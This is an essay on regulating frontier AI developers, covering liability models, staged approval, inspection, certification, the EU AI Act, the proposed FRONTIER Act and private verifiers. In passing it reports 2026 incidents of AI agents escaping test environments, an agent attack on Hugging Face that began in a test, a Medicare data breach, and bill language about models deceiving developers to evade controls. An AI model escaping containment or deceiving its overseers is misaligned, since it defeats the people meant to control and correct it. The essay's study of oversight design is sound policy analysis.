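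In a 1987 version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen show that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. If a company knows roughly how much care the law requires, a little extra makes it almost safe from liability, so it takes more care than it should. If it has almost no idea, it takes too little, because extra care barely reduces its risk of liability and it might escape liability even if it is careless. They contrast car accidents, a familiar harm with well-established legal standards, with genetic engineering, which was new at the time and highly uncertain.

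#### A worked example

Suppose that if a developer spends *x* million dollars on precautions, the expected harm is (100 − *x*)²/100 million dollars. The expected harm is $100 million if the developer spends nothing and $25 million if it spends $50 million. Spending $50 million is ideal because it minimizes the sum of precaution spending and expected harm. The table shows what the developer would actually spend if it thought every standard in the given range was equally likely.

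| What the developer expects a court to require | Legal minimum | What the developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $50 million | None | $50 million |
| $40–60 million | None | $58 million |
| $0–100 million | None | $42 million |
| $25–100 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| $50–100 million | $50 million | $59 million |

The $25 million minimum raises the developer's spending even though it was already spending $42 million. The developer knows that no court will accept less than $25 million, so it expects courts to be stricter on average. A minimum of $50 million makes the developer spend too much.

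Kolstad and colleagues find that when liability also applies, a legislature should usually set the minimum level of care below the ideal level. It should set no minimum if uncertainty about how courts will rule is already making companies too careful.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a comment on the article, completes the argument by adding a mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion about combining the two for harms, such as death, that money can't fully compensate.

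Frontier AI looks more like genetic engineering in the 1980s than like driving, because courts have had little opportunity to decide how much testing a careful developer would do. A modest legal minimum could therefore make developers more careful. But Kolstad and colleagues leave bankruptcy out of their model and assume that the regulator always enforces the minimum. They recommend regulation alone when nobody could win a lawsuit, which they think might be true of a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic. The regulator should then set the minimum at the ideal level of care. A legislature might therefore set a fairly low minimum for ordinary harms and a much stricter one for catastrophic risks.

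### A test of limited size, then a decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer who thinks a new AI system is less risky than the rest of society does. For example, suppose society puts the chance that the system will do $1 billion of harm at 10%, and the developer puts it at 2%. The developer would earn $60 million from releasing the system, an amount equal to its full benefit to users.

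Even if the developer could pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay only $20 million and would release the system. Society would expect to lose $40 million. Liability fails here because of this disagreement, and the problem would be worse if the company couldn't pay.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the tax would also need to lead developers to try a system on the right number of people before a full release. To set it correctly, the regulator would need to know what each developer believes. Developers would exaggerate their worries, because pessimistic developers would owe less under the tax formula.

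Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by controlling the release directly, in two stages:

1. If there is little uncertainty about the harm to others, the regulator approves the system immediately. Otherwise, it limits the developer to a test on a set number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

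A larger test is more likely to reveal the risks but exposes more people to them. When a test is needed, the best number of users is

*κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N* / *κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. Here *N* is the population and *κ* is the number of users at which the test is certain to be informative. *α* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small tests reveal more. *Λ* is the expected benefit of learning about the system before a full release, divided by the net cost of exposing one more person to it now.

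For example, in a population of 1 million, with *κ* at 100,000, *α* at 0.5 and *Λ* at 0.04, the best test has 4,000 users and a 20% chance of being informative. The developer's value of *Λ* will be higher, because the developer is optimistic and ignores most of the harm to other people. If its value is three times as high, it will want to test the system on 36,000 users, nine times as many.

This is why Guerreiro and colleagues think that simpler policies are insufficient. If a government bans only the riskiest systems, developers will still test moderately risky ones on too many people. If it relies on liability, optimistic developers will take too many risks. The two-stage policy works even when developers' liability is limited. (A tax that took all the revenue of any developer who departed from the prescribed test would work equally well, but it would be a regulation in all but name.)

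The model relies on assumptions that a critic would dispute. It evaluates every policy by society's beliefs, so an optimistic developer is wrong by definition. If developers are optimistic because they know more, as Shavell's first consideration suggests, the regulator will block some useful systems. The model also assumes that a regulator can reverse a release, which isn't true once a developer has published an AI system's weights and people have copied them. A test on 4,000 users could reveal common harms, such as fraud, but would probably miss a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.

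### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A rule about what a company must do before releasing a system can be checked after the release. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which somebody checks compliance. It divides an algorithm's life into three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A rule can be checked later than the stage it governs, but not earlier.

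They are most interested in rules about the trained algorithm itself. A rule written before training has to be general because nobody knows yet what the algorithm will look like. A penalty for bad outcomes can punish a company for bad luck. But a regulator can examine the trained algorithm to see what the company chose to do, before anyone gets hurt. This kind of examination has no close equivalent for human judgment, because people can't write down in full how they will decide.

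Gillis and colleagues illustrate this with a lender whose training data suggest either that the economy will probably be strong or that it will certainly be weak. The lender prefers a risky lending algorithm in both cases, while the regulator wants risky lending in the first case and conservative lending in the second. Inspecting the algorithm and its training data costs the regulator *c*.

| Policy | What the lender does | Regulator's expected payoff | If *c* is 1 |
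|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Always lends riskily | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | Always lends conservatively | 2 | 2 |
| Inspection before every deployment | Follows the data | 2.75 − *c* | 1.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Follows the data | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 2.5 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious, because even a sensible risky loan sometimes turns out badly. Inspecting only after a bad outcome gives the lender the same incentives as inspecting every time, but the regulator pays for an inspection only a quarter of the time. A lighter penalty of exactly the right size would also work in this example, without any inspections. Gillis and colleagues warn that such penalties may fail in other cases if the lender has limited liability.

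Applied to AI, this policy would combine fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight. A report of an incident would prompt an inspection of what the developer had done beforehand, and the developer would pay a penalty only if it had broken a rule. This would suit incidents that are noticeable, not too harmful, and that the developer could afford to pay for. If a regulator has limited ability to punish a company after deployment, Gillis and colleagues recommend enforcing the rule before deployment instead.

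Even an inspection between training and release might come too late to prevent some of the harm from frontier AI, because many of the 2026 incidents happened while developers were still training or testing their models. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between development and deployment can blur when companies test their systems repeatedly. Rules for frontier developers therefore need to cover how they train and test models, as well as which models they release.

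Inspectors also need a description of the algorithm that includes the right details. In the example, a summary would be useless to the regulator if it showed whether the algorithm was noisy or accurate but not whether it was risky or conservative. A similar problem arises if a government's tests measure how well a model answers questions about biology but not whether it evades its developer's controls.

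### Approval before release

A requirement to get government approval before releasing a model applies even to a developer that couldn't pay damages. If the developer fails to show that the model is safe enough, it can't sell the model. The usual example is the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They see several reasons to think that it would fit frontier AI poorly if governments simply copied it:

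- It is hard to say what the product is. A drug has a fixed chemical composition, but developers update their models, and customers adapt them and connect them to new tools.
- Some of the possible harms are so poorly understood that nobody can assign them meaningful probabilities. A drug trial can measure whether patients recover, but there is no equivalent measurement for the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.
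- Risks can spread from one system or person to others, including people who never used the model.
- Different organisations may train a model, adapt it and sell products based on it, so it isn't obvious which of them should need approval.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving their tests.

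Speed is another difficulty. A ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for a new drug, would last almost three release cycles at the 110-day pace that Gomez and colleagues reported. A government could avoid this delay by approving a developer's procedures instead of each model, or by requiring approval only for models with certain dangerous capabilities. But good procedures don't guarantee a safe model, and the government would need reliable tests to identify models with those capabilities.

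Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy is also a form of approval regulation, and it addresses one of the objections by letting the regulator learn from a limited release. It doesn't help with models that a developer uses only internally, unless internal use also needs approval. The most useful form of approval might therefore be a licence to train and operate the most dangerous models, which would depend less on defining a finished product.

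### Principles first and rules later

A legislature that doesn't know which precautions work could start with broad principles. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues proposed this in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might require developers to keep their models secure, while a rule might list the steps they must take before anyone can copy a model's weights.

Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to follow their wording rather than their purpose. Principles are more adaptable but more expensive to enforce, because a regulator has to judge whether each company's approach is good enough. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build their own expertise. As everyone learns what works, the requirements should probably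 become more specific.

The recommendation rests on three assumptions: that people understand the risks poorly and the risks are changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The incidents of 2026 support the first two. The third depends partly on incentives, because developers may be the most capable of inventing better precautions but not have enough reason to do so.

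The proposal's main weakness is that it needs the most from regulators at the beginning, when they know the least. Without close supervision, developers can decide for themselves what counts as complying with a principle. A vague principle can also create the kind of uncertainty that, in Kolstad and colleagues' model, leads companies to take too little care, although the model deals with damages for negligence, which work somewhat differently from fines for violating principles.

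Principles may not become rules on schedule. Developers that have built their procedures around a vague principle may resist a stricter rule, and a busy regulator may not get around to writing one. A legislature could set deadlines for the regulator to either replace a principle with a rule or explain publicly why it hasn't.

Some precautions are already clear enough to be rules. For instance, a rule requiring developers to monitor AI agents during training and testing would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it wouldn't need to specify the monitoring software. A legislature could therefore write a few firm rules now and use principles for everything else.

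### Relying mainly on liability

Supporters of liability argue that it adapts to new technology even before regulators understand it. Their main answer to the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), which is not about AI, defends penalties after harm partly on the grounds that companies can be required to buy insurance.

An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that private insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than the government. Insurers can turn a vague threat of liability into specific safety measures, and they compete with one another to offer more coverage at a lower price. This works best when insurers have enough claims to learn from, as they do with fires and car accidents. No insurer has data on AI catastrophes, and competition could lead insurers to underprice risks that rarely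 materialise.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when a smaller accident could have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money.

In the earlier example, the developer's limited assets reduced its expected damages by $80 million. Suppose the same flaw also had a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident with $100 million of harm. Adding $1.6 billion to the damages for the smaller accident would offset this reduction, because a 5% chance of paying $1.6 billion adds $80 million to expected damages. The developer would then take the $50 million precaution.

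This is a clever solution, but it depends on warning accidents. If a flaw leads straight to catastrophe, no court can award the extra damages first. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which developers and inspectors already find difficult. In the example, the extra damages are 16 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A legislature might avoid some of these problems by creating a new kind of penalty, but this would make the proposal more like regulation.

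Unlike rules, liability gives a developer a reason to address a danger it knows about even after it has done everything the regulator asked. A law that protected developers from lawsuits whenever they complied with the rules would remove this incentive.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a system that deliberately gives up some liability. The government would license and oversee private bodies that set safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

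Private bodies could pay for scarce experts more easily than a government agency could, and update their standards without waiting for a legislature. Certification would also reduce what Kolstad and colleagues call uncertainty about the legal standard, because a developer would know what it had to do to avoid liability instead of guessing what a court might later consider reasonable. Hadfield and Clark's earlier proposal for regulatory markets also relies on licensed private regulators, but would require companies to buy their services.

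The most obvious danger is that certifiers will compete by being lenient, since developers can choose the least demanding one. Ball's answer is government oversight, with the power to revoke a negligent certifier's licence. But officials might hesitate to use that power because it would disrupt every developer the certifier had approved, including the careful ones. They would also need enough expertise to recognise a lenient certifier, and their lack of it was one reason for using private bodies.

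The judgment-proof problem also limits how much a developer would do to become certified. Suppose the $100 billion harm in the earlier example would come from a customer misusing the model. Because the developer has only $20 billion in assets, protection from the resulting lawsuits is worth $20 million to it. It would refuse to join if the certifier required the $50 million precaution, unless protection from more ordinary lawsuits was worth at least another $30 million. Ball's system would therefore work best if developers expected to lose many lawsuits over misuse. Weak liability law would make the protection less valuable and give developers less reason to accept strict standards.

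Victims would also be less likely to receive compensation. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but a criminal who used it to attack a hospital is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage. A legislature could address this by requiring certified developers to contribute to a compensation fund, or by protecting them only from damages above a certain amount. A developer that had to pay the first $5 billion, for instance, would still have some of its own money at risk. But it would also benefit less from certification, so the government might have to make certification compulsory to cover the developers whose models are most dangerous.

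## Laws and proposals that combine the layers

Most serious proposals for overseeing AI developers combine rules, inspections, reporting channels and penalties. A combination's effectiveness depends on whether the parts draw on different evidence and whether one part triggers another.

### How two weak methods work together

Suppose patrols catch a violation with probability 0.1 and alarms catch it with probability 0.3. If the two are independent, both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so together they catch 37% of violations. With the $500 million penalty from the earlier inspection example, patrols alone deter violations worth up to $50 million to the developer, and adding alarms raises that to $185 million.

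In practice, the two are rarely independent. Inspectors read the developer's logs, and an employee who raises an alarm may have learned of the problem from the same logs. Suppose only half of violations leave a trace in the logs and nobody can detect the rest. To catch 10% and 30% of all violations, patrols and alarms must catch 20% and 60% of the traceable ones. Together they then catch

0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) = 34%.

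Patrols now add four percentage points to what alarms catch alone, instead of seven. If only 30% of violations left a trace, alarms would catch all of those and patrols would add nothing. A second method is therefore most useful when it relies on evidence other than the developer's records, such as a victim's logs or the inspector's own tests.

Alarms can also direct inspections. Suppose developers break a rule on 20 of 1,000 occasions, and the regulator can carry out 26 inspections. If it chooses them at random and its inspectors recognise one violation in ten, it will usually catch nothing (the expected number is 0.05). Suppose instead that employees report six of the violations and, by mistake, 20 harmless cases. The regulator can inspect all 26, and inspectors who know from the reports what to look for might recognise half of the six real violations, catching three.

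A regulator that only followed alarms would never learn what they missed, so it also needs some inspections chosen independently of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose alarms reveal 60 violations over several years, while separate inspections find 20, including six that alarms had already revealed. Alarms therefore caught 30% of the violations that inspectors found. If alarms caught the same share of all violations, there were about 200, including 126 that neither alarms nor inspections found.

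This estimate also depends on independence. If half of the 200 violations left no trace, the overlap would be about 12 instead of six, and the regulator would estimate only 100 violations, missing the untraceable ones.

A simpler test is to send a dummy report through a channel and time the response. This might have exposed the weakness of the Services Australia inbox that received OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

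### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines the layers more completely than any other law in force. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

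A developer can follow the EU's code of practice to show that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

#### Four ways for outsiders to raise an alarm

Besides developers' own reports, the act gives the authorities four sources of alarms:

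- A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.
- Whistleblowers who report breaches of the act have protection from retaliation under a separate EU directive.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the act calls downstream providers, can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.
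- Anyone can complain to a national authority.

The panel is the most expert of these sentinels, but its members don't work inside the developers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it questioned Anthropic and OpenAI, though the advice seems to have been informal rather than a qualified alert.

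Whistleblowers inside a company see more than outsiders do. The directive protects them when they report breaches, and the act's duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that an employee could describe many serious dangers as breaches of it, even if no specific rule covers them.

Citizens have the least direct route. National authorities don't supervise general-purpose models, so they would have to pass a complaint about one to the AI Office. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

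#### Which incidents count

The act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The distinction between systems and models is awkward, and the definition shares a limitation with California's, in that a developer that catches its model escaping from a test before anyone suffers serious harm may have nothing to report.

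Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the act applies to models still in testing. The act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face.

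On that reading, the law applies to a careless test only after containment has failed, so a developer that ran the same test and was lucky would not be in breach. On a stronger reading, the duty to assess and reduce risks covers those that arise during development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading would let the Commission act before an escape, but the companies would probably contest it in court.

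#### Powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

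The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team has 38 people and the compliance team has 34, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks to study one question at one company. That suggests the EU unit's 36 people could run about 14 such assessments at once if they had no other work. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks (biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation). Studying each of them at five developers would take 20 assessments, so the unit is somewhat too small for the job.

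Getting access to models may have been a bigger obstacle than staffing. The Next Web reports that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now require access, but its evaluators will still need suitable tests and enough time to run them.

#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The second set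 was a simple form of police-patrol oversight, because an official could find the violation by checking whether a document existed.

The AI Office's questions about the summer's incidents looked more like a response to alarms. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. On 6 November, the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

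ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. So the duty to report was working, at least in part, but the regulator still couldn't count the incidents.

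KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced any fine or restriction under its new powers over models.

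### The FRONTIER Act

The closest American equivalent, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

The bill as introduced sorts developers into three tiers, with duties that accumulate. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, gives the thresholds.

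| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, an annual independent audit and public registration |
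| Very large | The same tests, at $5 billion and $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The lowest tier has no revenue test, so it would cover a company that trains a powerful model and sells nothing. The highest tier would cover about five companies. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but apparently not lower them, which is a weakness if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

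#### What the bill would catch

Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. The bill's definition is much broader than those of California and New York, which mostly require death or injury. A model that broke out of a test environment would probably count as out of control, though the bill should make this explicit. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach would then both have been reportable, but a 72-hour deadline would not have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner.

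The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill also introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would apparently not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack.

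#### Who could act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophe was imminent. Its threshold for a catastrophe is about the same as California's. An order would last 45 days provisionally and 90 days once final, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Defying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, or criminal charges if the defiance was wilful.

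These would be strong powers, but the bill connects them poorly to its alarms. An IVO that saw an imminent catastrophe would have to tell the government within 72 hours, but only the very large developers would have an IVO. Incident reports from other developers would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have no duty to pass them on. The bill also gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or testimony, so a developer could refuse to explain a brief and puzzling report.

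The bill also lacks the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could use the bill's confidential reporting channel but would have to rely on other laws if their employer retaliated. The bill provides no money. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a version of the summer legislation, apparently the longer draft, that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

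#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Vedomosti reports that Obernolte still hopes to pass AI legislation before then.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, which would displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. On 19 November, she published an outline that would displace only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*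 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Whether states can regulate AI developers affects how likely violations are to be caught, as well as how easily companies can comply. A single federal regime is simpler for companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. But if a federal regulator and a state regulator each had an independent 20% chance of catching a violation, removing the state regulator would cut the chance that at least one catches it from 36% to 20%. The reduction would be smaller if both relied on the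 same developer reports, or if the state left the work to the federal regulator.

### Should private verifiers do the inspecting?

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the government would license private bodies called IVOs, and the largest developers would have to retain one. The IVO would assess the developer throughout the year, rather than once a year as an annual auditor does.

The case for IVOs, like the case for Ball's certifiers, rests mainly on expertise and speed. Several bodies could also try different testing methods at once. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, has no obvious commercial stake in it. It says it accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

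The obvious objection, again as with Ball's certifiers, is that developers would be hiring their own referees and could choose lenient ones.

Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from each of five clients. An honest but harsh report would lose it one client, and so $5 million a year. A lenient report would keep the client, but if the government noticed and revoked the verifier's licence, the verifier would lose all $25 million. The lenient report therefore has the higher expected loss if the government has more than a 20% chance of noticing. A verifier with only one client would lose $5 million either way, so the lenient report would have the lower expected loss unless the government was certain to notice.

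*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes capping the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. In this example, a 20% cap means that a 20% chance of discovery is enough. But if a verifier worked only for the roughly five very large developers and they paid similar fees, a 20% cap would force it to work for all of them. That would leave little room for competing verifiers unless they also had other clients. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, so a very small market would have a weaker cap.

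ARI's other safeguards don't depend on the number of clients:

- Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator administers, so no developer could threaten to withhold payment.
- Verifiers would rotate, and rules would limit the movement of staff between them and developers.
- In a mature market, each developer would have two verifiers for each kind of risk. It would choose one, and the government would assign the other.
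- A marked difference between two assessments would lead to a review.

Pairing a chosen verifier with an assigned one is probably the most valuable of these. If the chosen verifier catches 10% of violations and the assigned one catches 40%, together they catch 46% if they work independently, only slightly more than the assigned verifier alone. But over time, the gap between their reports would show that the chosen verifier was too lenient or too unskilled to keep its licence.

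A more basic reply to the objection is that the government could assess developers itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, which isn't obviously true with about five frontier developers. Government inspectors might be quicker to establish, harder to capture, and have better access to the classified information that some tests require. Even AAL-3 audits of five developers, at several million dollars a year each, would fit within the $100 million proposed for CAISI. Hiring would be harder, because the same few experts can earn far more in industry.

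ARI would also start with government examiners, because it sees no healthy market for private verifiers today. It would bring in private verifiers only where a regulator certified that enough competent ones existed. It expects the eventual shortage of examiners to come from the growing number of models and risks. Even after that, the government would carry out some examinations of every kind so that its staff could judge the quality of the private ones. This is the strongest answer to the referee problem, but IVOs are attractive because they reduce the need for public expertise, and ARI's approach gives up much of that advantage.

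ARI would let the government shield verifiers from some lawsuits while official examiners duplicate their work, but not once the public depends on the verifiers. It would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination.

#### California's two bills

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. It resembles Ball's proposal and has the same weakness with judgment-proof developers, those without enough money to pay damages in full.

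AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and would create a way for people to report misconduct by auditors. The reporting channel would add fire-alarm oversight of the auditors, who carry out the police-patrol oversight. A junior auditor who saw a partner soften a finding could use this channel, and might otherwise have nobody outside the firm to tell. Neither bill was in force in December 2026.

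### Three blueprints compared

ARI's blueprint, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint and the September 2026 White House accord combine similar parts but give the government very different amounts of power.

| | ARI's blueprint | OpenAI's blueprint | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in advance | Minimum federal standards for each developer's safety framework | Published frameworks, risk evaluations and protection for model weights | Internal controls that companies promise to adopt |
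| Patrol | Government examiners, later joined by IVOs | CAISI evaluation before release, and an annual audit | An outside auditor |
| Alarm | Incident reports and protected whistleblowers | Reports of incidents with deployed models, and protected whistleblowers | No binding duty to report |
| Penalty | Penalties in the statute, and no immunity from lawsuits | Unspecified penalties, and liability for severe harm | None |
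| Who can stop a release | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | The developer | The developer |

ARI's proposal connects the layers most directly. An incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could start an examination, and an examiner who saw an imminent danger that the rules didn't cover would have to report it at once. That finding could support an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers would also have to report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and again within four business days of any major change. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful report alone, which would remove some of the incentive to hide bad news.

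All this would require a capable regulator from the beginning, and ARI does not estimate the budget. Officials would also have to decide what counts as adequate safety before anyone knows much about which precautions work. ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the standards, but wants the government to make the final decision.

OpenAI's blueprint would require less of the government and leaves more undecided. It would protect whistleblowers who report "severe risks", but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint does not define the term. The institute compares this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The incident reports OpenAI proposes would also cover only deployed models, which would exclude most of the 2026 incidents unless Congress defined "deployed"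 to include internal testing.

Its most debatable feature is that a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Five developers that each released a major model every 110 days would release about 17 a year. If CAISI could evaluate ten, seven would reach the public without a completed evaluation. OpenAI can fairly argue that a slow agency shouldn't be able to block useful products indefinitely. The institute suggests a compromise in which CAISI would get a limited extension but not a veto.

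OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, but the evaluation methods and qualified auditors that its proposed federal system needs don't yet exist. If the override came first, developers might spend years under neither the state laws nor the federal system. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, differs most from OpenAI's on the power to stop a release. It would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed a test, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

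The accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps White House displeasure. That displeasure may matter, since ARI claims that the administration already prevents some releases based on criteria it has not specified. Informal pressure can work quickly, but developers can't plan around it, and the public can't check whether officials apply it fairly.

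### Which parts have operated

Few of these mechanisms have been used all the way from discovering a violation to penalizing it. In the EU, developers have filed incident reports and answered formal questions, and the scientific panel has advised the AI Office, but the power to restrict a model remains untested. In the United States, California's reporting rules are in force, and Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily admitted outside evaluators. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. The FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs and emergency orders have not been put into practice, and neither has anything in ARI's and OpenAI's blueprints that would need a new federal law.

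Nobody appears to have evaluated a whole regime. The EU's is the obvious candidate, but its enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026. It will also be hard to evaluate later, because only a handful of developers are involved and they sell much the same models everywhere, whereas Cook and Fortunato could compare thousands of police agencies in states with stronger and weaker legislatures. If the EU's rules make developers more careful, Americans may benefit too, and a comparison between Europe and the United States would not show that effect.

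ARI would have the Government Accountability Office review each part of its system before the law expired after nine years. At the recent pace, a developer would release about 30 major models in that time. A regulator could start learning how well the system works much sooner by recording, for every incident, who noticed it first, how long the news took to reach the regulator, and whether another channel should have caught it. The AI Office's November questions about the number and location of incidents are a start on such a record, but developers supply the answers.
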